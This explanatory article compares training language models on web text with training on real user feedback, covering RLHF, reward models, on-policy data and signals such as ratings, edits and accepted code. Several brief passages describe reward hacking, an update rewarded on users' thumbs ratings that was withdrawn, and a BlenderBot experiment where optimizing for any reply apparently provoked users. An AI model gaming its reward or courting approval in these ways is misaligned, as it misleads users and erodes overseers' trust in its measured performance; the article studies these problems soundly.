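# Training language models on real user feedback compared with web text

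## How models are trained on web text and on feedback

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train them first on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, and then on a much smaller set of examples and judgments that show what a good answer looks like. Developers pay people for many of those judgments, but users also react to answers when they press a thumbs-up button, correct a mistake, rephrase a question, keep the code or close the window. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone. Developers now train on some of these users' reactions too. Understanding what each kind of training does to a model is the first step in working out what these reactions add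 to web text, and whether they make a model more helpful or only better liked.

### Pretraining: predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the standard definition of a language model. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these. For a text of three tokens it is

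$$P_\theta(x_1, x_2, x_3) = P_\theta(x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts the next one.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a web corpus (a fixed collection of text from the internet, filtered for training) through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

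$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11.

When a model is trained on web text, its loss depends only on how well it predicts each token. A true sentence and a false one have the same loss if they are equally predictable, and so do a script that runs and one that crashes.

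Most companies keep their training corpora private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released the data for every stage of their models' training in *Olmo 3*. Their pretraining mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled sites, made up 76.1% of it, and program code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, made up another 6.89%. The team scored web pages for quality with a classifier, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They chose the proportions of topics and sources by training many small models on different mixtures and estimating from the results which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. A web corpus therefore reflects a good deal of judgment by developers about documents, but no input from the people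 who later use the model.

Pretraining also takes most of the time. For the largest Olmo 3 model, it lasted about 47 days, compared with about nine for everything that followed. The two stages are not fully separate, because late in those 47 days the team trained the model on a special mix of 100 billion tokens, about 6% of which were instructions with answers. This order of stages is common. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes it for another open model, starting with 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code.

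### Post-training: good answers, then a reward

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Given the line "Write a Python script that renames my photos", it may write a second exercise, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises on the web. Post-training shapes how the model responds to requests.

It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model on them with next-token prediction, as defined in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model has trained on. The loss is therefore the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally count only the response tokens, so that the model learns to write answers, not requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT, describes the training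 data as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to produce the ideal response. It also rewards the model for matching that response, so a script that works just as well but does the job differently gets no credit. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI systems. Reinforcement learning makes use of this difference. The model writes its own responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores each one, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

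At this point it helps to regard the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in a given context $x$. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term, $r(x,y)$, is the reward, a number measuring how good response $y$ is in context $x$. Training tries to raise its average, denoted by $\mathbb{E}$, over prompts from a collection $D$ and responses generated by the policy. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is often a supervised fine-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy,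 and is zero when they are the same. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger.

As an example of this trade-off, suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy under this objective picks the higher-reward response 55% of the time when $\beta = 5$, 73% when $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% when $\beta = 0.2$.

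The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because the learned reward is an estimate, and a policy that only maximizes it may exploit its errors. Researchers call the result reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward that does not serve the reward's purpose. The penalty limits how far the policy can change to exploit these errors, but it does not remove them. If the reward consistently favours long answers, answers will still get longer, only more slowly.

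The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a response. Developers train it on comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the usual formulation the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

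so only the difference between the two scores matters. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has ever read, which is its whole use and also the source of its errors.

When a computer can check an answer, a fixed rule can replace the reward model, for example by testing whether a mathematical result matches the solution or whether a program passes its tests. Developers combine several sources of reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. In an April 2025 update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it began to withdraw the update three days later. Sharma and colleagues observe that post-training now goes well beyond human feedback and uses much synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, though human feedback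 remains central.

### What one feedback record contains

A feedback record has three parts: the context $x$, which is the request and any earlier conversation; the model's response $y$; and the user's reaction $z$. The reaction may be explicit feedback (a rating the user gives on purpose) or implicit feedback (behaviour from which a developer infers whether the user was satisfied).

Suppose a model could answer a request in three ways, A, B and C. If it gives A and the user presses thumbs-down, the record contains only the context, A and the thumbs-down. It doesn't show whether B, C or any other response would have pleased the user, who saw only A. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that machine pays but nothing about the machines beside it.

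In web text, the token that came next gives the model a target at every position, regardless of what the model would have written. Training raises that token's probability, which lowers the combined probability of all other tokens because the probabilities must add up to one. A thumbs-down doesn't provide a target because it doesn't show what the model should have written instead.

Collecting more feedback records helps less than one might expect, because they mostly cover the responses the model already tends to give. If the model answers one kind of request with response A in 98 conversations out of 100 and with response B in the other two, the developer soon has a fair estimate of how users react to A, a very poor one for B, and none for C, which the model never wrote.

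Some products show two responses side by side and ask the user to choose, so the feedback covers only those two responses. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the answers were so similar in content that choosing between them could provide little information. He also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", since the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

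### Annotators and users

The most common name for training with a learned reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The feedback can come from two groups of people in very different positions.

Developers or their contractors pay annotators to compare or rate responses. The annotators follow written guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In his example of a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, the contractor delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. He writes that professional workforces like this produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Users, by contrast, are trying to get something done, have no guidelines, and give feedback only incidentally, if at all. Applications increasingly ask them to rate responses or choose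 between them, but whether a company trains on this feedback or only uses it to compare models varies by application.

Lambert had drawn this distinction in 2022 in *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He ranked paid comments on a model's outputs above signals from ordinary use in quality, but noted that signals from use are more plentiful. By quality he largely meant directness, and on that measure the ranking is hard to dispute, because an annotator's choice is a judgment of the response, while a user may leave because they are satisfied, annoyed or interrupted. However, the user is often better placed than the annotator to know whether the response was useful.

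The difference shows when someone asks for a short Python program that renames the photos in a folder by the date they were taken.

The web corpus may well contain such a program. Olmo 3's code, for instance, came from public GitHub repositories that its suppliers had filtered for educational value. The corpus records the program as its author left it, perhaps with comments. It may also contain a forum thread where someone else who tried the program complains that it failed. That complaint is feedback on a person's program, not the model's, and under the next-token loss it is just more text to predict, so it does not lower the probability of the faulty program above it.

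An annotator sees the request and two programs the model wrote, and picks the second because it is easier to follow and warns before it changes any file names. The record holds the request, both programs and the choice. Unlike the corpus or an ordinary user rating, it shows which of two of the model's own answers a person preferred. But the annotator has no holiday photos to rename, so unless the guidelines require a test on real files, they might choose a program that reads well over one that works.

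A user with two thousand photos asks for a program to name them by the date they were taken, and receives one program. It runs without an error, but it reads the date of the file instead of the date the camera stored inside it, so it names every photo after the day the user copied it from the phone. The user replies that all the dates are wrong. The record now contains the request, the program and a correction that describes a fault that shows up only on real files. The correction doesn't establish that the program an annotator preferred would have done better. If the user had given up and renamed the photos by hand, the record would have ended with the program, just as it would have if the program had worked.

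### On-policy and off-policy data

The complaint about the dates concerns a program that a particular version of a model wrote. Training data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy when another model or an earlier version wrote them. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* explains that in strict reinforcement learning usage, on-policy data must come from the exact current policy (here, the model), so a single update makes the previous batch out of date. People who train language models use the term more loosely and count responses from the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning.

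The distinction matters because a model improves by learning about responses it is likely to give. Suppose the next version reads the camera's date correctly but overwrites one of two photos taken in the same second. It can learn little from a thousand old complaints about wrong dates, none of which mentions the lost photo. Lambert cites research that found on-policy comparisons particularly important for RLHF, but concedes that there is little published evidence that they are needed. He says supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction because it starts directly from the pretrained model and needs no contrast between better and worse responses.

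Text that people wrote for the web is off-policy for every model. A developer has more control with annotators, and can send them responses from the newest checkpoint in each round. Lambert mentions 14 such rounds in the data collection for Meta's Llama 2. This work costs money and requires planning, because contractors book their staff weeks ahead and a batch that arrives before the developer can use it becomes outdated. Users generate on-policy records every day at almost no extra cost, as long as the version they are talking to is the one in training. All of those records become off-policy when the company releases the next version.

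## Deciding what web text can supply and what needs user feedback

When a model writes a program that names photos after the wrong date, the cause may be one of two faults. The model may never have learned that cameras store the date inside the image file, in which case more text about image files would help. Or it may have learned this but still write the more common kind of program, which reads the date of the file. It then needs some sign that this program doesn't work for people. A developer can often tell the two cases apart by asking the model for the program a hundred times. If three of the hundred programs read the camera's date, the model has the knowledge, and training has to make it use that knowledge more often.

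### How the two sources differ

Web text is far larger than any public collection of user reactions. One of the biggest collections, WildChat-1M, holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and in 1.25% the user expressed praise or satisfaction. The retries with feedback averaged 272 characters. If their share holds across all conversations, at about 2.5 turns per conversation, there are roughly 670,000 of them, or some 45 million tokens at four characters per token. Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at 5.9 trillion tokens, was about 130,000 times larger.

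A company with its own chatbot has much more. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users wrote one such message a week, they would produce about 2.8 trillion tokens of feedback in a year, nearly half of Olmo 3's mix. Few users are likely to write that much, but for the largest companies the number of words may not be the main limit. The content is a bigger limit, because a message like "Shorter, please" is useful feedback but doesn't teach a model subjects such as chemistry.

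The breadth of user requests and web text is harder to compare. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 requests from WildChat and 500 from each of two sets of annotator feedback, converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between requests in each set. WildChat's requests were the most varied, scoring 0.865, against 0.848 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The lead over HelpSteer2 is small, and neither comparison set is a web corpus. A web crawl also covers subjects that no user has yet asked a chatbot about, although neither web authors nor chatbot users are a representative sample of humanity.

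Neither web text nor user feedback costs much to collect. Common Crawl's archive is free, so a developer pays mainly for filtering it and for the computing time to train on it. A company that runs a chatbot gets users' reactions as a by-product. Jin and colleagues point out that this feedback grows with use, whereas annotated data grow with the labelling budget. However, the company first needs a popular product, and then has to separate the useful reactions from the rest.

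Web text and user feedback also become outdated in different ways. A 2009 web page about the periodic table is still good training material, but one about tax rates may do harm. Feedback is usually recent, so it reflects new software and new worries, but it becomes off-policy when the next version of the model is released.

A single page of text carries much more information than a single rating. If a model typically gives the token that comes next a probability of one quarter, each token carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and a page of 1,000 tokens carries 2,000. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, and only about 0.29 if 95% of ratings are positive, because a developer could have guessed most of them. These figures overstate the page's relative value, since many of its bits record such things as whether the author wrote "begin" or "start". The rating records how a user received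 this model's answer to this request, which a developer badly wants to know.

### What each source cannot teach

Pretraining scores a model only on text that somebody else wrote, so no amount of pretraining can show that a photo program the model wrote has failed. Two models with the same loss can fail on different requests. Pretraining also teaches the model to continue people's writing, but in use it has to continue its own. If it chooses an unsuitable library in the first line of a program, it has to write the rest around that choice, and the web may have few examples of programs written that way.

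Web text still helps indirectly. A model trained on thousands of forum threads containing faulty programs and the replies to them can use what it learned to criticize its own programs. It is predicting faults from what usually goes wrong, so it may well miss one that shows up only on one user's photos.

Reinforcement learning from user feedback can make a good answer more frequent only if the model already produces it now and then. A model that had never seen Portuguese might build a ten-word sentence by picking at random from 1,000 common Portuguese words, which gives $10^{30}$ possible results. Even if a trillion of them were acceptable answers to a request, the chance of producing one would be one in $10^{18}$. Users would see only gibberish, and each thumbs-down would rule out just one of the possible results.

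Someone who asks for the boiling point of a compound usually doesn't know it, so they can't rate the answer. A user who does know may reply that ethanol boils at 78 °C, not 87 °C. That reply supplies the fact, but it is a very short text by an author of unknown reliability, whereas chemistry handbooks contain thousands of such facts in checked tables.

### Votes inside web text

User reactions have shaped web corpora for years. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million documents linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit. They used only posts with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, and treated the score as a sign that other users had found the linked page interesting, educational or just funny.

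Later filters used such votes to select pages that nobody had voted on. *DataComp-LM* (Li et al., 2024) trained a quality classifier partly on high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and used it to choose pages from Common Crawl. The forum's voters thus influenced which web pages a model learned from.

Votes can also train a reward model directly. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, a score of

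$$\mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person who asked accepted the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with −1 for answers whose votes were negative overall. Pairs of answers to the same question then became comparisons. Training on these first meant that the reward model needed fewer comparisons from annotators later. In this formula an accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4, and so does an answer with fifteen upvotes that the asker did not accept. The asker is the one person known to have had the problem, and their verdict counts for as much as one doubling of the votes from everyone else.

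Most voters read an answer and judge whether it looks right, clear or amusing. Some have tried it, but the vote doesn't record which voters did. A vote also depends on how many people saw the answer and when. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues built from comments in 18 Reddit forums, partly corrects for this by using a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so its higher score can't be due to having been up longer. Earlier votes also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average.

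Votes in web corpora record real reactions and are worth using. But people cast them on other people's writing, so they can help a model learn what readers generally like without showing whether its own answer to a given request was useful. The closest evidence of that in a web crawl is a chat that someone posted online with a complaint about it, and that chat was with an older model.

### Does human text limit what models can learn?

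In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that existing text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. A model trained to imitate the experts of 300 years ago would explain the physical world with Newton's mechanics. To get further, it would have to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

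They are just as critical of much human feedback. An annotator who rates a cake recipe by reading it judges it before anyone has baked the cake, and so can't reward a good idea that the annotator fails to recognize. Someone who has eaten the cake can report how it turned out. User feedback includes both kinds of judgment. A user who gives a thumbs-up as soon as a script appears is guessing, much like the annotator, while one who writes back after running the script is reporting what happened. Jin and colleagues make conversations with users a central part of this programme because, they argue, these systems are meant to help people.

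However, a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When it chose only its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500, which is a real gain but still a club player's rating. It outperformed the players because they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

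The usual reply to Silver and Sutton's emphasis on experience is that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, and later training mainly selects which of its possible behaviours it shows. OpenAI's InstructGPT was the early case that made this view plausible. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the pretrained model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's responses to some 33,000. The team trained InstructGPT using supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

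The small model had learned to answer the request. It is unlikely to have acquired more knowledge than a model a hundred times its size. For the largest InstructGPT, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, yet the model also became better at following instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered them in English. Its ability in those languages must have come from pretraining. The training also lowered scores on several standard tests, including translation from French. The team reversed most of this decline by mixing next-token prediction back into the reinforcement learning.

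Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, so the training reflected what people ask for. Contractors judged the answers, and customers' opinions of them were not used. InstructGPT is often cited as the start of learning from users, but this is only partly right.

In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. It did well enough against commercial chatbots to lead them to hypothesize that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it the style in which to use them. Leading developers still describe the stages in similar terms. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the field's many other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body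 of data. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge.

### What the pretraining losses of 2026 show

Pachocki's post can also be used to test the idea that text is running out. Developers had previously kept their pretraining losses secret, but OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models that have only been pretrained) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an unreleased model. It measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the next-token loss averaged over all tokens.

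Pretraining loss has kept falling, which it should not have done if useful text had run out and nothing could replace it. The decline did nearly stop for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

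Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. The company's loss curve shows a large drop for an internal model from November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

There are some doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can by itself shift a per-token average. The sample is also all code, and newer models train on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* seems to weaken this last objection. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a mixed collection, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the three losses were closely correlated.

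So pretraining has not reached its limit, and the flat years were a poor guide to what followed. The implications for the supply of text are less clear, because a developer can also lower the loss with a larger model, a better training method, text generated by other models or a better mix of the pages it already has. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. None of this requires new human writing. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best web pages up to seven times, which suggests that good text is scarce even when text in general is not. Silver and Sutton may therefore be right that the best sources are nearly used up, but they were wrong if they took this to mean that learning from text was close to its limit.

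A falling loss also doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies use the loss to agree on when to slow down. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

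Ivanov's estimate for open models is similar in size. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

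These figures are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the reply, in which post-training only adjusts style. They fit a weaker version quite well, in which post-training only makes the model choose the right step more often from among steps it could already take. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it 35% of the time, which to anyone using the model is a new ability. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in several open models trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models matched or beat them when given a great many attempts.

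These gains are not evidence for user feedback, though. Raschka writes that most of the attention in this period went to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a computer checks the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that heavier reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of longer reasoning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of its four measures, based on unusual programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. Kaplan also warns that this kind of training carries a greater risk of models straying from what people intend. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed environments, among the thousands it has for training, contributed to recent incidents.

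User feedback is left with a narrower job than either side of the argument suggests. It can't replace text as a source of knowledge, and where a computer can check the answer, a test is cheaper and more reliable than a user's reaction. It matters most where success depends on what the user wanted or on circumstances that only the user can see. A developer can sort a model's faults accordingly:

| Fault | Data most likely to correct it | Why |
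|---|---|---|
| The model barely knows Portuguese or organic chemistry | Web text, books and reference works | It writes too few good answers for feedback to reinforce |
| It doesn't know about a recent event or a new software version | New text, or a search when it answers | The missing fact is not in its training data |
| It continues a request instead of answering it | A few thousand example answers | The abilities are there, and examples show which to use |
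| It solves a mathematics problem once in fifty attempts | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | A computer can pick out the successful attempt |
| Its answers are too long or too formal | Comparisons by annotators, then users' ratings and edits | Annotators can judge general style, but tastes differ between users |
| It misunderstands what people mean by a vague request | Users' corrections and rephrased requests | Only the user knows what they meant |
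| Its program reads well but fails on the user's own files | Users' corrections and outcome signals | The fault appears only in use |
| It gives a wrong drug dose that sounds plausible | Medical texts and expert annotators | Most users can't detect the error, and may approve of the answer |

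## Choosing which user signal to record

The user who received the faulty photo program replied that the dates were wrong. They could also have pressed thumbs-down, asked for another version, fixed the code themselves or stopped using the chatbot. Each reaction leaves a different record, and the developer has to decide which records to train on.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why Meta chose to record the heart emoji, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and easy to interpret as positive or negative. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes", which they check later by examining models trained on the signal. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out how soon a signal arrives and whether the quality of the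 response caused it.

### Thumbs and emoji

A rating is the simplest signal, a button press that often comes within seconds of the answer.

Users rarely rate responses, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant in Google's internal code editor. Over nine weeks, 372 developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so it takes about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 responses with hearts in Meta's training set. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would need 27 years to collect that many, so hearts meet the availability criterion only for a company of Meta's size.

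Meta also counted every response without a heart as a negative example. Most of these were probably acceptable answers whose readers simply moved on.

A heart clearly shows that a user was pleased, but not what pleased them. Han and colleagues found that hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give one to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users seldom react positively to a refusal, even when refusing was right. The reward model trained on these data was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so a signal can meet all three of Meta's criteria and still be a weak indicator of accuracy.

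A company that records only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may see much more positive feedback than one that reads users' messages. Sharma and colleagues report that 75.7% of ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, but they warn that the users who rate are self-selected. Among Cider Chat messages that expressed a feeling about the previous answer, about seven in eight were negative. Nam and colleagues suggest a reason: users have to explain a problem to get a better answer, but have no such need to write praise. The comparison is rough because the products and their users differ.

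### Follow-up messages and regeneration requests

Users can give feedback through their next message without extra effort, because they are writing it anyway. Makers of voice assistants were already using users' reactions as feedback before chatbots became common. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists stopping the assistant, talking over it, leaving halfway, rephrasing the request, and starting the next turn with "no" or "I said".

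How often this signal occurs depends heavily on how it is defined. In Cider Chat, about 8% of turns expressed a positive or negative feeling, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own. The developers worked on public projects and had chosen to share their logs. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. Part of the gap between 8% and 46% may come from the kind of tool, but the definitions also differ. A search for sentiment misses corrections that express no emotion, such as "Use the other library."

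A third of Cider Chat's conversations had only one user message, so there is no follow-up to show whether the user was satisfied or gave up.

Users' follow-up messages also depend on things other than the answer. People change their minds or have bad days. They also paste in error messages, which a classifier can mistake for anger, as happened in Cider Chat. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating messages that try to repair the answer from those that move on. This is difficult, and *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) reports that dissatisfaction can be detected from the next message only "to some extent".

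Whether the user replied is easy to record, but it can be a misleading signal of response quality. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used data from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to train classifiers that predicted different user reactions. They then had the model write 20 candidate responses and picked the one with the highest score. When they selected for getting any reply, people liked the responses no better than the original model's, and the share of controversial ones rose from 17% to 24.5%. When they selected for joyful replies of at least five words, people preferred the new responses by 9.5 percentage points, and the controversial share fell to 8.5%. The researchers suspect that the system selected for any reply was provoking users into answering. In a coding tool, a long conversation may mean that the user is having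 trouble. Cider Chat's negative conversations averaged about ten turns, and its positive ones about six.

Users can regenerate a response to get another answer to the same message. This signal arrives within seconds and gives the developer two responses to the same context, which is otherwise rare in user data. However, users may regenerate without disliking the first answer, because they want ten slogans to choose from or because the connection failed. Regenerating also doesn't show that the second answer was better, unless the user then copies it or continues from it. Nam and colleagues list high regeneration rates among the possible signs that users are struggling, which still need to be checked against the satisfaction users express.

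### Edits to the output

When a user corrects the model's draft inside the product, the log can hold both versions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that this record contains three kinds of feedback. The two versions give a comparison, since the user's is presumably better. The user's version can also serve as an example answer for supervised fine-tuning. The amount of editing gives a rough score, since a good draft needs little editing.

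The score is the weakest of the three. Changing one digit in a drug dose is a small edit that fixes a serious mistake, while reformatting a whole document is a large edit that may fix nothing. People also edit to suit their own taste or their employer's style, and many copy the text into another program, where their edits aren't logged.

People also often delete bad output instead of fixing it, so there are fewer edits to record. In SWE-chat, developers deleted almost 30% of agent-written code before saving the rest in a commit (a recorded change to the project), and they rewrote far less by hand. A deletion, like a thumbs-down, shows that the user didn't want the code but doesn't provide a better version.

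When the product records the user's work also matters. GitHub first tried using code from pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review, to train a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model was too cautious and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show only the final state of the code. They don't record the order of the edits or the edits the programmer abandoned, and they include almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone.

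### Accepted and surviving code

GitHub's Copilot shows suggested code in grey as the programmer types, and the programmer presses tab to accept it. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that users accept. For years it was the obvious thing to measure, because users' responses come within seconds and in huge numbers.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tested whether acceptance rate tracks productivity by matching 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to their usage logs. These users accepted 27% of suggestions. Acceptance rate correlated with perceived productivity more strongly than any other measure did, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between users. About 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. The researchers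 were surprised to find no correlation between the share that lasted ten minutes and perceived productivity. They suggest that a rough draft to tinker with may help more than a perfect but obvious line.

Acceptance also varied with things unrelated to the model. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The paper warns that a company could raise the rate just by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other.

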